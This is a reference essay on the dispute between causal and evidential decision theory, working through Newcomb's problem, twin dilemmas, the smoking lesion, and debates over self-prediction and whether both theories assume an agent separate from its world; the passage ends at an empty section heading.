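# The agent–environment boundary in the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory

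## The two decision rules and what it means to separate an agent from its world

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that bears on the result. An agent is anyone or anything that chooses between acts. The usual rule is to maximize expected utility: for each act, multiply the value of every possible outcome by its probability, add up the products, and choose the act with the highest sum. This rule does not specify which probability to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the conditional probability of an outcome given the act, so the agent chooses the act given which it expects the best outcome. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would cause. The two theories agree when an act is correlated with an outcome only because it helps to cause it, which is true most of the time. They disagree in a small family of cases, which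 philosophers have argued about since 1969.

Some researchers suspect that the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory rests on a hidden premise. They think both theories treat the agent as separate from the world it acts on, whereas real agents are part of the world, which may also contain copies or predictions of them. To test this suspicion, we first need to state the dispute precisely.

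### Newcomb's problem

The central case is a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb and first published by Nozick (1969) in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Some time ago, a predictor examined you. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to one-box, and left the box empty if it expected you to two-box. Nobody can change the contents now. Nozick assumes only that you are almost certain the prediction is correct. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, make the predictor 99% accurate, which simplifies the arithmetic.

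| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under EDT you ask how likely the box is to be full, given each act. If you take one box, the chance is 0.99; if you take both, it is 0.01. So:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore favours one box by a wide margin. Under CDT your act cannot alter the contents, so the probability p that the box is full must be the same in both rows. One box is worth $1,000,000p. Both boxes are worth $1,001,000p + $1,000(1 − p), or $1,000,000p + $1,000, which is $1,000 more than one box whatever p is.

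This conflict arises even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If its accuracy is q, EDT favours one box when 1,000,000q > 1,001,000(1 − q) + 1,000q, which simplifies to q > 0.5005. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives the general rule: if r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one, the theories disagree once the predictor's reliability, averaged over the two acts, exceeds (1 + r)/2.

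This low threshold helps answer the common complaint that the problem is science fiction. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes examiners who could reach the required accuracy with present-day means, by exploiting statistical patterns in the people they examine. He also states conditions that most versions of the problem leave implicit. The chooser must have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, since earlier thinking might causally influence the prediction. Nothing she knows, including how her deliberation has gone so far, should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy given her choice. Otherwise, she might have private information that weakens the link between her act and the contents of the box, which would also weaken the evidential case for taking one box.

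One-boxers argue that money is the only thing at stake, and nearly everyone who took one box left with a million dollars, while nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a two-boxer reply. People in business class are richer than people in economy, but buying a more expensive ticket will not make you rich. Similarly, the one-boxers already had a million in front of them and gave up the extra $1,000. The chapter also describes a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wishes you well. She would tell you to take both boxes whether it was full or empty. You know her advice without hearing it, so two-boxers see no reason not to follow it.

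These exchanges rest on a technical disagreement about when it is valid to reason that "whatever the state of the world, this act is better". The same chapter describes a student who argues that she will either pass or fail, that studying spoils her fun in both cases, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as independent of studying. Everyone agrees that the states must be independent of the acts, but EDT requires probabilistic independence and CDT requires causal independence. The contents of Newcomb's box are causally independent of the choice but probabilistically dependent on it, so each side can accuse the other of the student's mistake.

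Neal counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

### One graph, two formulas

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, reduce the disagreement to a single term. They draw a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with three nodes: a hidden state s, an act a and an outcome e. The hidden state influences both the act and the outcome, and the act influences the outcome. In Newcomb's problem s stands for the contents of the box, together with whatever it was about the chooser that the predictor read. The joint probability splits along the arrows:

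P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

Write u(e) for the value of an outcome. The two theories then rank acts by these sums:

EDT: Σₑ Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a) · u(e)

CDT: Σₑ Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s) · u(e)

The two rules differ only in how they weight the hidden state s. EDT treats the act a as evidence about s and uses P(s | a), while CDT uses P(s), the probability s had before anyone considered the act.

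CDT's weight comes from an intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl wrote as the do-operator. To intervene on the act is to set it by hand, so that its usual causes no longer govern it. This cuts the arrow from s to a on the graph and removes the factor P(a | s) from the joint probability. With a set to the chosen act in the remaining factors, this leaves P(s) · P(e | s, a). Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the same operation with equations. Each variable has an equation that gives its value from the values of its causes. To intervene on a variable, you delete its equation and replace the variable with a constant in all the others. A barometer shows how this differs from ordinary conditioning. You should expect rain if you read a low value, but pushing the needle down with your finger tells you nothing about the weather.

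Suppose the box is equally likely to be full or empty before you consider your act, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Conditioning on one-boxing raises the probability of a full box from 0.5 to 0.99, and conditioning on two-boxing lowers it to 0.01, which gives the EDT figures above. Intervening on the act leaves the probability at 0.5 in both cases, so CDT values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000.

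CDT thus needs a causal graph, which EDT does not. Everitt and colleagues prove that one can always merge the hidden states into a single state and treat the leftover uncertainty as chance, without altering any probability that the agent could observe. In Newcomb's problem, this turns one-boxing into a lottery ticket with a 0.99 chance of a million. EDT's answer stays the same, but CDT now recommends one-boxing too, because with only one hidden state P(s) and P(s | a) both equal 1. A causal theorist will rightly object that the lottery description is false, since somebody filled the box before the choice. But CDT's verdict then depends on a prior decision about which uncertainties existed before the act and which the act creates. Everitt and colleagues call the general principle for making that decision an open question.

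### Twins and smokers

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two people who reason identically sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, both get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Under EDT you should cooperate, because your cooperating is excellent evidence that your twin cooperates too. Under CDT you should defect, because your twin's choice does not depend causally on yours and you get $1,000 more by defecting whatever your twin does. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, cooperation is auspicious but not efficacious.

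The payoffs in this prisoner's dilemma exactly match those in Newcomb's problem, and Lewis argued that the two puzzles are the same. He observed that the essential feature of Newcomb's problem is that the million depends on a process that could be used to predict your choice and that you cannot affect. The best such process is to build a replica of you, put it in a replica of your situation, and watch what it does. A fellow prisoner who resembles you is also a replica, though perhaps a poor one. Lewis would defect however close the resemblance, for the same reason that he would take both boxes however good the predictor.

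CDT and EDT can disagree even when two agents are only loosely alike. In the textbook chapter's example, two prisoners each get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent, while a lone confessor goes free and the silent partner gets eight. If you are 80% confident that your partner will do as you do, your expected sentence is 2.4 years if you stay silent and 4 if you confess, so EDT favours silence, while CDT still favours confessing. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein consider a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents, which can never act differently. CDT's argument for defection compares cooperating with defecting while holding the other agent's act fixed, so one of the two outcomes it compares is always impossible.

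The smoking lesion case prompts the opposite intuition. In this case, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a fondness for smoking, so smokers get cancer more often. You would enjoy smoking and must decide whether to do it. If smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10, and the probability of cancer is 0.8 if you smoke and 0.2 if you do not, the chapter's EDT calculation gives −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so EDT recommends abstaining. Everitt and colleagues give the CDT calculation in their version of the case, where a parasite makes people want to stroke kittens. With an even prior chance of illness, CDT gives −4 for the pleasant act and −5 for refraining. Many people side with CDT here, since abstaining would deprive you of a pleasure only to avoid a symptom of the lesion.

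Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence, which holds that the case is misdescribed. If the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, you can notice that desire, and smoking then gives you no further evidence about the lesion. The desire screens off the act from the illness, so once you know of the desire, P(s | a) equals P(s), and EDT permits smoking too. This defence works only if the agent can observe the relevant part of itself, so EDT's verdict depends on how much the agent knows about its own workings.

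Yudkowsky and Soares see a further difference between the cases, because the predictor in Newcomb's problem has an accurate model of the chooser's reasoning and the lesion does not. Neither P(s | a) nor P(s) reflects this difference. Renaming the parts of Newcomb's problem can turn it into the smoking lesion without changing any of the numbers, so each decision rule recommends the corresponding act in both cases.

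### The claim and its four parts

The claim under test is that EDT and CDT both assume an agent separate from its world, and that their disagreement rests on this assumption. No single author defends both parts. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) come closest to the first in *Embedded Agency*, writing that "dualistic assumptions show up all over our current best theories of rational agency". They also trace Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma to the possibility that an agent smaller than its environment shares it with copies of itself. They suggest that whether you control one copy or both depends on where you draw the boundary around yourself. Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to supporting the second part. They argue that both theories construct faulty hypotheticals, because when an agent imagines a different act, EDT preserves too many correlations and CDT too few.

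Others explain the stalemate differently. Neal blames a failure to think about the problem in concrete terms, and holds that CDT gives the right answer when people do. Sjölander blames loose definitions, and complains that authors call one theory better than another without saying what it means for a theory to perform well. If either is right, the separation of agent and world may have little to do with the stalemate.

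Demski and Garrabrant explain the separation through two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy is a robot trying to improve the world she is in. She is made of the same material as the rest of that world and is smaller than the whole. Alexei satisfies the separation assumption, while Emmy, an embedded agent, does not. The assumption has several parts, and a theory might drop one and keep the others. The four-part division below is this reference's own.

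*Given options*, the part that concerns choice, means that the available acts are fixed in advance and each is open to the agent. For Alexei, the game is a function from button presses to pictures, and he looks for the best input. Emmy has no such function. Her act is itself a fact about her world, and she will perform only one, so it is unclear what it means to assign values to the others. Both formulas above take the list of acts as given.

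The next part, *no models of the agent*, is that the world contains no copy, prediction or simulation of the agent. Nothing in Alexei's game resembles Alexei, whereas Emmy's world could contain a second Emmy. Newcomb's predictor and the twin both break this condition, and how they break it may matter. Neal argues that if the prediction comes from a full simulation of the chooser's thoughts, she cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation, and that even CDT then recommends taking one box, since her choice may be the one that leads the predictor to fill it.

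*No self-prediction* means that the agent's beliefs do not already settle what it will do. Alexei never has to think about himself, but Emmy can study her own construction and may become certain that she will take one box. She then gives taking both a probability of zero, so the conditional probability that EDT needs for that act is zero divided by zero. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the agent's model gives every act a positive probability. CDT's formula contains no such division, though its P(s) may still change with what the agent expects itself to do.

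*Logical omniscience*, finally, is the assumption that the agent can hold a full model of its world and knows everything that follows from it. Alexei may wonder which game he is playing, but he always knows how a given game will respond to a given input. Emmy is part of her world, so she cannot fit a detailed model of it in her head, and she has to act before she has worked out all the consequences of her beliefs. The parts are not independent, since an agent that had a full model of a deterministic world including itself, and knew everything that follows from it, would also know its own next act.

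EDT and CDT may not make the assumption at all. Everitt and colleagues class both as non-dualistic, in contrast to Leonard Savage's older framework, because both allow a hidden state to influence the act. They add that neither is "fully physicalistic", since neither has the agent model its environment as containing itself, and a purely causal graph cannot represent the logical tie between two runs of the same program. We therefore have to ask separately, for each part of the assumption, whether the theories need it and what happens to their disagreement without it.

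### Three possible results

If the theories do need some part of the assumption and we give that part up, the dispute might be *settled*, meaning that both sides come to agree. For example, suppose two walkers disagree about which of two paths is the quicker way home, and both assume that the bridge on the lower path is open. When they learn from a notice that the bridge is shut, they agree to take the upper path.

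Or the dispute might be *better posed*, meaning that a sharper question with a checkable answer replaces the old one. For example, two friends disagree about which of two houses is bigger, until they notice that one means height and the other floor area. They need to know which house will fit a family of six, and they can find out from the floor plans, though neither friend has won the original argument.

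The remaining possibility is that the same dispute has only moved elsewhere. Suppose a couple quarrel over whether to save a bonus or spend it. They agree to divide it between two accounts, one for savings and one for holidays. Then they quarrel over how much to put in each, and the one who wanted to save the bonus wants more of it to go into savings.

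## How acts came to be part of the world described, 1954 to 1981

### Savage keeps acts out of the states

The theory that economists still treat as standard comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who published it in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes its main feature as a sharp distinction between states of the world and acts. States lie outside the chooser's control. She does not know which one obtains, so she gives each a probability. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state: taking an umbrella, for instance, assigns "dry" to rain and "needlessly laden" to sunshine. She has preferences among acts but gives them no probabilities. If f(s) is the consequence of act f in state s, the value of f is:

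Σₛ P(s) · u(f(s))

P(s) is the same for every act, so the formula can't treat an act as evidence about the state. The theory clearly makes the separation assumption, since the act affects the world from outside, as Alexei's button presses affect his video game.

To apply the formula to Newcomb's problem, you must first list the states. The obvious list is "box full" and "box empty". Taking both boxes then wins by dominance, which means that it does better in every state. But Nozick noticed in 1969 that the states can also be "prediction right" and "prediction wrong", which gives a different table:

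| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates now. If you are 99% sure that the prediction is right whichever act you choose, the expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. EDT gives the same figures, but this calculation uses only Savage's formula.

Both lists work in the formula, because exactly one state on each list obtains and the state and the act together fix the payout. They also describe the same facts, since "box full" is equivalent to "you take one box and the prediction is right, or you take both and it is wrong". Requiring states to be independent of acts does not settle which list to use, because the two meanings of "independent" favour different lists. Suppose the predictor's accuracy is q for either act. The probability of a full box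 is then q if you take one box and 1 − q if you take both, and these are equal only when q is one half. So with any predictor better than a coin toss, "right" and "wrong" are probabilistically independent of your act, while "full" and "empty" are not. But "full" and "empty" are the causally independent states, because the money is already in the box or not, whereas you can still make a finished prediction wrong by doing the opposite.

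Savage's rule that states lie outside the chooser's control picks out "full" and "empty" only with the help of a prior causal judgement. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, reads the theory in this spirit, holding that it gives the right answers if you choose states that your acts do not causally influence. But the formula does not specify which states those are, and an evidential theorist will say that a causal judgement is the wrong kind to make. Everitt and colleagues find the same gap in a different way. In their notation, Savage's theory starts from a function that takes each act a to a probability distribution Pₐ over outcomes, and in Newcomb's problem it is unclear what Pₐ should be. Using P(e | a) gives EDT, and using P(e | do(a)) gives CDT.

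Nozick thought neither principle was right in every case. He objected to Savage's unrestricted use of dominance, which fails when acts influence the states, as with the student who decides not to study. He also objected to always weighting states by their probability given the act, even when the act has no influence on them. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had set out that rule in *The Logic of Decision* (1965).

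### Jeffrey puts acts among the facts

Jeffrey's *Decision*, a later chapter on the theory, explains how a chooser's acts enter the description of the world. He starts from the account of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, in which adopting an option means adopting a probability distribution over states of nature, and each state has the same value whichever option you adopt. That seems too restrictive, because you might try to gain $1,000 by work or by theft, and prefer honest money. Jeffrey therefore splits the state "success" into "success by work" and "success by theft". Each state then has a fixed value again, but it now includes what you did. He calls this a "naturalistic view of the decision-maker", whose choices share a single space with the states of the rest of nature.

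In this space an act is a proposition, on a par with "it will rain tomorrow". To choose is to make a proposition true. The agent has a probability for each act before deciding, and the value of an act, which Jeffrey calls its desirability, is the utility the agent expects given that the proposition is true:

des(A) = Σₛ P(s | A) · u(s and A)

This is EDT. Its conditional probabilities are unavoidable once states can mention acts, as an example adapted from Nozick shows. Ticket A pays $10 if you choose ticket B, and ticket B pays $5 if you choose ticket A. You may choose only one, so neither ticket can pay. Suppose you plan to decide by tossing a coin, so you give each choice a probability of one half. If you weight the payouts by these unconditional probabilities, ticket A seems worth $5 and ticket B $2.50. Conditional probabilities give the correct value of zero for both.

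Jeffrey's change puts sunshine and one-boxing on the same scale of preference, although an agent controls only the one-boxing. Skyrms points out that it also suits decisions made in sequence. The choice of a career is first a possible consequence of choosing a university, then an act, and later part of the state of the world in which you look for a house. Savage's framework requires a new division into acts, states and consequences at each stage, while Jeffrey's uses the same proposition throughout and changes only its probability.

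The change also has a drawback, because nothing in the space itself marks some propositions as acts. To apply the theory, Skyrms explains, you have to identify a set of propositions that are each "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". This takes causal judgement, even though Jeffrey wanted a theory without causal notions and kept them out of the formula itself.

### Three causal replies

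The philosopher Robert Stalnaker had only just come across Newcomb's problem when he wrote to David Lewis about it on 21 May 1972. Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, thought that two-boxing was plainly rational, and proposed a new definition of expected utility to match. Write A > S for the conditional "if I were to do A, S would be the case". Then:

u(A) = Σₛ P(A > S) · u(S)

Stalnaker differs from Jeffrey in using the probability of a conditional instead of a conditional probability. His reason was that deliberation compares what will happen if you do one thing with what would happen if you did another. An act can be evidence for a good state without contributing to it, and "only an ostrich" would count that as a reason to act. In Newcomb's problem, if you have taken both boxes, you should bet that you will not find the million, though you should have bet that you would if you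 had taken only one. This gives you no cause for regret, because acting differently could have changed only the fair odds on the bet.

He also saw that the definition could handle uncertainty about which causal hypothesis is true. A man might think it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a gene inclines people to both. Suppose that 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers get cancer, and that his smoking would not alter his view of which hypothesis is true. His probabilities of cancer conditional on smoking and on not smoking then differ by 20 percentage points. But quitting would cut his risk by 20 points on the causal hypothesis and leave it unchanged on the genetic one. The probabilities of the two counterfactuals therefore differ by only 10 points, which is the difference he should weigh against the pleasure of smoking.

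Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed this idea into a full theory, which they published in 1978. They began from the observation that someone facing a major decision rationally asks, of each act, what would happen if she performed it. With □→ for the counterfactual, their formula is:

U(a) = Σₒ P(a □→ o) · u(o)

Let p be the probability that the opaque box in Newcomb's problem is full. "If I took one box, I would get $1,000,000" and "if I took both, I would get $1,001,000" are both true exactly when the box is full, so each has probability p. The expected payoff of two-boxing is therefore $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing, as it was under the formula with the do-operator.

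The result depends on how you read the counterfactual. Someone might say, "If I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, so the box would have been full." This is a backtracking counterfactual, which reasons from an imagined act to what must have come before it. On this reading, the probability that you would get the million if you took one box is 0.99, and the same formula recommends one-boxing. The causal theorist therefore has to hold the past fixed and vary only the act. In *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, Dorst argues that anyone drawn to Gibbard and Harper's approach must either accept a theory much closer to EDT than it looks or stop explaining CDT through counterfactuals.

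In *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), Lewis gave a version that puts the causal facts into the states. Jeffrey's theory was simple and elegant, he wrote, but in Newcomb problems it recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news" about matters beyond your control. He thought it worked elsewhere only because the causal relations happened to be favourable. His own states are dependency hypotheses, each of which is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. If K is such a hypothesis and V(A and K) is the value of doing A when K is true, then:

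U(A) = Σₖ P(K) · V(A and K)

Huttegger explains why the probability of the act plays no part here. The hypotheses already contain everything the act can bring about, so their unconditional probabilities are all that a causal theorist needs. In Newcomb's problem there are four of them:

| Dependency hypothesis | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Full whatever you do | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
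| Empty whatever you do | $0 | $1,000 |
| Full only if you take one | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Full only if you take both | $0 | $1,001,000 |

Someone who is certain that nobody can affect the past gives the last two hypotheses zero probability, and two-boxing wins by $1,000. "Prediction right" is not on the list because it does not describe how the contents depend on the act. To see how much the result depends on that certainty, let k be the probability that the box is full only if you take one, and keep the last hypothesis at zero. One-boxing gains $999,000 if the box is full only when you take one, and loses $1,000 otherwise, so Lewis's formula favours one box when k exceeds one in a thousand. CDT's advice to take both boxes therefore requires both the formula and a very firm belief that the contents do not depend on the choice. Stalnaker made the same proviso in his letter.

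Lewis believed that the causal theorists of his day shared one idea and differed mainly in emphasis and formulation. His view fits Newcomb's problem, where the probability that an act would lead to an outcome is the total probability of the dependency hypotheses on which it does, so his sum and Gibbard and Harper's give the same value. Rabinowicz, in *Letters from Long Ago*, recalls finding Lewis's view too ecumenical and writing a paper against it in 1982. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, still considers it an open question whether the formal treatments are all equivalent.

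In Fusco's example, learning that you own a Rolex gives you evidence that you are rich, but bringing it about that you own one leaves you poorer than before. EDT evaluates an act as something you learn you have done, and CDT evaluates it as something you bring about. Skyrms shows that the two differ little formally, because Jeffrey's value for an act equals its causal value once the agent has updated on the news that she performs it.

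### Do the two theories stand outside the world?

The historical order suggests that the separation belongs to Savage and that both later theories gave it up. Everitt and colleagues hold this view because both theories let a hidden state influence the act. Huttegger agrees that both depart from Savage, but because the agent can now have probabilities for acts and for states given acts. He adds that Lewis otherwise stays quite close to Savage, since dependency hypotheses are again states beyond the agent's control. Huttegger thinks the two theories describe the agent's beliefs in the same way and differ only on how she should evaluate her acts.

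Topper (2020) argues the other side in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*. He defends functional decision theory (FDT), under which you choose as if you were fixing the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. He calls a CDT agent dualistic because it is "outside" its own causal model, which represents none of the agent's inner workings. He thinks the agent goes wrong in Newcomb's problem because it has no model of its own decision function, and so cannot tell that the prediction depends on the same function as the act.

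This is too strong as a claim about what a CDT agent believes. Topper's own causal graph of Newcomb's problem under CDT represents the agent by a node for its disposition, with arrows to both the act and the prediction, and he allows that node to take any possible decision function as its value. His better argument is that, to evaluate an act, a CDT agent cuts the arrow from disposition to act and holds the prediction fixed. Even an agent that knew it was facing its own twin would cut the connection before using it. While comparing its options, it treats each act as if nothing had caused it.

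A causal theorist can reply that she does not believe any such thing. She cuts the arrow only to separate what the act causes from what it indicates. Lewis's version cuts no arrows but has the same effect, because it weights each dependency hypothesis K by P(K) and ignores what the act would reveal about K. So a CDT agent treats herself as part of the world in her beliefs, but not when she supposes that she performs an act. An EDT agent treats herself as part of the world in both cases. Topper directs the charge of dualism only at CDT, and notes that EDT does not treat actions as special variables.

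The claim that both theories presuppose a separate agent therefore fails as it stands, though separation does matter to the dispute. When two people agree about a case such as Newcomb's problem and still choose differently, they disagree about whether to count what an act reveals about its own causes. Causal decision theory leaves this out, which keeps the agent separate for the purpose of comparing acts, while evidential decision theory counts it and gives up that separation. If the theories do share a premise, it must be one of the four parts of the assumption, some of which hold up much better than others.

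Both theories take the set of options as given. Savage lists the acts as functions, Jeffrey lists them as propositions in the agent's power, and the causal theorists adopt the list. When Everitt and colleagues fit EDT and CDT into Savage's framework, each theory supplies the distribution Pₐ, and the agent then picks the best option from a fixed set. Jeffrey came closest to questioning that set. He considered the hypothesis that a gene inclines people both to smoke and to get cancer, which the statistician R. A. Fisher had urged people to take seriously in the 1950s. Suppose smokers with the bad form of the gene have a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and those with the good form have a 50% chance. Jeffrey argued that a smoker who believes this should see himself as already committed to one of two gambles, without knowing which. Continuing and quitting are then not options for him, and EDT's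 preference for quitting only ranks them as news. Jeffrey took this as a reason to exclude such cases from decision theory. In the problems he regarded as genuine, the agent still treats the probabilities of its options as inputs on which everything else depends.

Both theories allow the world to contain models of the agent. Savage's states may include a predictor, but his framework has no probabilities of states given acts, so it cannot express the correlation between the prediction and the choice. Jeffrey's framework can, and Lewis's agent has the same conditional probabilities, though she does not use them to rank her acts. As with the smoking lesion, however, both can express only a correlation, so they cannot distinguish a prediction based on a questionnaire from an equally accurate one made by running an exact copy of the agent.

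Savage, Jeffrey and Lewis differ on whether an agent can predict its own acts. Savage rules this out by giving acts no probability. Jeffrey's agent may be nearly certain of its next act, but complete certainty brings back the division by zero. Everitt and colleagues avoid that problem with a model that leaves every act possible, but they also assume that the agent in fact follows a deterministic policy, and they acknowledge that the model must then differ from reality. Lewis's formula allows complete certainty as long as each act and dependency hypothesis together fix an outcome, since the agent can value that outcome without expecting to reach it.

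Jeffrey also thought that descriptions of Newcomb problems often contain too much information about the agent's own choice. Let p and p′ be the probabilities of a full box given one-boxing and two-boxing, and let q be the probability that you one-box given that the box is full. By Bayes' rule, the odds that you will one-box are:

P(one box) / P(both boxes) = q·p′ / ((1 − q)·p)

If p and q are both 0.99 and p′ is 0.01, the odds of one-boxing are even. Anyone who accepts these figures as fixed must remain 50% confident that she will one-box for as long as she deliberates, so she can never make up her mind. Jeffrey concluded that such problems are ill posed as decisions. His objection does not apply to the version given earlier, which states the predictor's accuracy only for each act, and so fixes p and p′ but lets q change as the chooser makes up her mind.

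None of these changes removed the assumption of logical omniscience. As Fusco explains, Jeffrey and those who followed him treat both acts and states as sets of possible worlds. A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so it corresponds to the set of all worlds, which always has probability 1. An agent modelled this way can be unsure what a predictor wrote down last week, but not what a given program will output on a given input. This is true in both EDT and CDT, even when the program is the agent's own decision procedure.

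## Whether an agent can predict its own choice, from 1977

Jeffrey's formula for the value of an act A uses P(s | A), which is P(s and A) divided by P(A), so an agent needs a probability for each of its options to compare them. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, thought it absurd that anyone should have such probabilities for things under his own control. If he was right, nobody can use Jeffrey's formula as it stands while deciding. Spohn wanted decision theory to keep the part of the separation assumption called no self-prediction. Several of his opponents gave it up, and some of them concluded that an agent who knows itself well enough will find no conflict between EDT and CDT.

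### Betting on your own choice

Spohn had two arguments. One is that you choose the act you like most, however likely you think you are to choose it, so the probabilities you assign to your acts don't affect your decision. The other concerns bets, which philosophers often use to measure belief. If you would pay up to 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, your probability of rain is 0.7.

Suppose you are choosing between red and white wine, and red is worth $2 more to you. Someone offers you bets that pay out if you choose white. If a bet costs $97 and pays $100, you gain $3 by accepting it and choosing white, so you do. If it costs $1 and pays $4, you again gain $3 and do the same. But if it costs $1 and pays $2, you would gain only $1, so you refuse it and drink red. Your decisions depend only on the size of the gain, and no probability of choosing white could explain why you accept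 bets priced at 97% and 25% of the payout but refuse one at 50%.

Isaac Levi gave the view its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, imagines someone who prefers option a to option b and can buy a bet that pays a sum S if she chooses a. She can buy the bet and then choose a, so any price up to S is acceptable. If her betting rate is her probability, she is certain that she will choose a. Then b is no longer a possibility for her, and she has no use for a rule for choosing between them. Levi accepts that an agent could coherently have probabilities for her own acts as long as she never used them to calculate expected values, but they would be "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned".

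Hájek (2016) replies in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that a bet can change the belief it is meant to measure. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so. Odd betting rates may therefore mean that bets are a poor measure of beliefs about one's own acts, not that there are no such beliefs. He also points out that a person can be certain she will choose rationally before she knows which option is rational. An ideal reasoner might see the answer at once, but then she would not need to deliberate. Levi's argument thus works best for a logically omniscient agent.

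Hájek adds that beliefs about acts are hard to isolate from other beliefs. If you are sure that your twin will do as you do, any probability you give to his act is also a probability for yours. In Newcomb's problem, your probability that the box is full likewise fixes your probability of taking one box. If the predictor is 99% accurate for either act and y is your probability of taking one box, your probability that the box is full must be 0.99y + 0.01(1 − y), so if you think it equally likely to be full or empty, you are committed to y = 0.5. Banning probabilities for acts would therefore also rule out the probabilities of states, P(s), that CDT uses. A causal theorist can do without P(s) in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever P(s) is, but not in every problem.

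The philosopher James Joyce, whom Hájek follows on this point, holds that a deliberating agent has better evidence about her choice than any onlooker, because she is the one making it. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, uses this to answer Jeffrey's objection that some Newcomb problems are not genuine decisions. Joyce argues that as the agent makes up her mind, she creates evidence about her act that outweighs any earlier correlation between acts and states. He concludes that the problems are genuine decisions and counterexamples to EDT.

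Part of the dispute may be about words. Liu and Price, in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, argue that Levi's slogan is true if degrees of belief are defined by betting behaviour, but false under a trivial extension of that definition. Vavova, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), thinks that Hájek missed the most plausible version of the thesis and that a real puzzle remains about how an agent who is deciding should treat evidence of what she is likely to do. Even if Spohn was right, EDT could still work if conditional probabilities are treated as basic, as Hájek prefers, instead of being defined by a ratio. P(s | A) would then make sense without P(A).

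### Hidden causes that work through beliefs and desires

If an agent can have beliefs about what it will do, it can also have beliefs about why. In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells used this to generalize the tickle defence. In the original version, a smoker notices her craving, and her act then tells her nothing more about her health. Suppose that a gene causes both cancer and a craving for cigarettes, and that half of a group of 200 people have the craving:

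| | Smokers | of whom have the gene | Non-smokers | of whom have the gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | 90 | 72 | 10 | 8 |
| No craving | 10 | 2 | 90 | 18 |
| Everyone | 100 | 74 | 100 | 26 |

In the whole group, 74% of smokers have the gene, compared with 26% of non-smokers, so smoking seems to be bad news. But whether or not they smoke, 80% of people with the craving have the gene, and 20% of people without the craving do. Once you know whether you have the craving, your decision gives you no further evidence about the gene, so EDT permits you to smoke.

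Most hidden causes do not produce a craving that the agent can notice. Eells therefore proposed the "metatickle", a proposition that describes the agent's own beliefs and desires, which any reflective agent could know. He assumed that a hidden cause can influence a rational person's choice only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act seem best. He also assumed that she believes this about herself.

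Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out what follows. Let T be the metatickle, C the hidden cause and A the act. For someone who knows T, the cause makes no further difference to the act:

P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not-C)

Independence is symmetric, so the act makes no difference to the probability of the cause. Since the act and the hidden state s are correlated only through that cause, P(s | A and T) = P(s | T). The agent already knows T, so EDT now gives s the same weight as CDT does. In Newcomb's problem, EDT therefore now recommends taking both boxes, as CDT already did.

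Jeffrey offered a similar defence that did not mention common causes. He thought a person acts on the probabilities and preferences she has at the end of deliberation, and that by then her act gives her no new evidence. But neither he nor Eells explained in enough detail how she gets to that point. Huttegger considers this the most glaring gap in their case, because thinking about a Newcomb problem changes the beliefs that the metatickle is supposed to describe.

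### Changing your mind step by step

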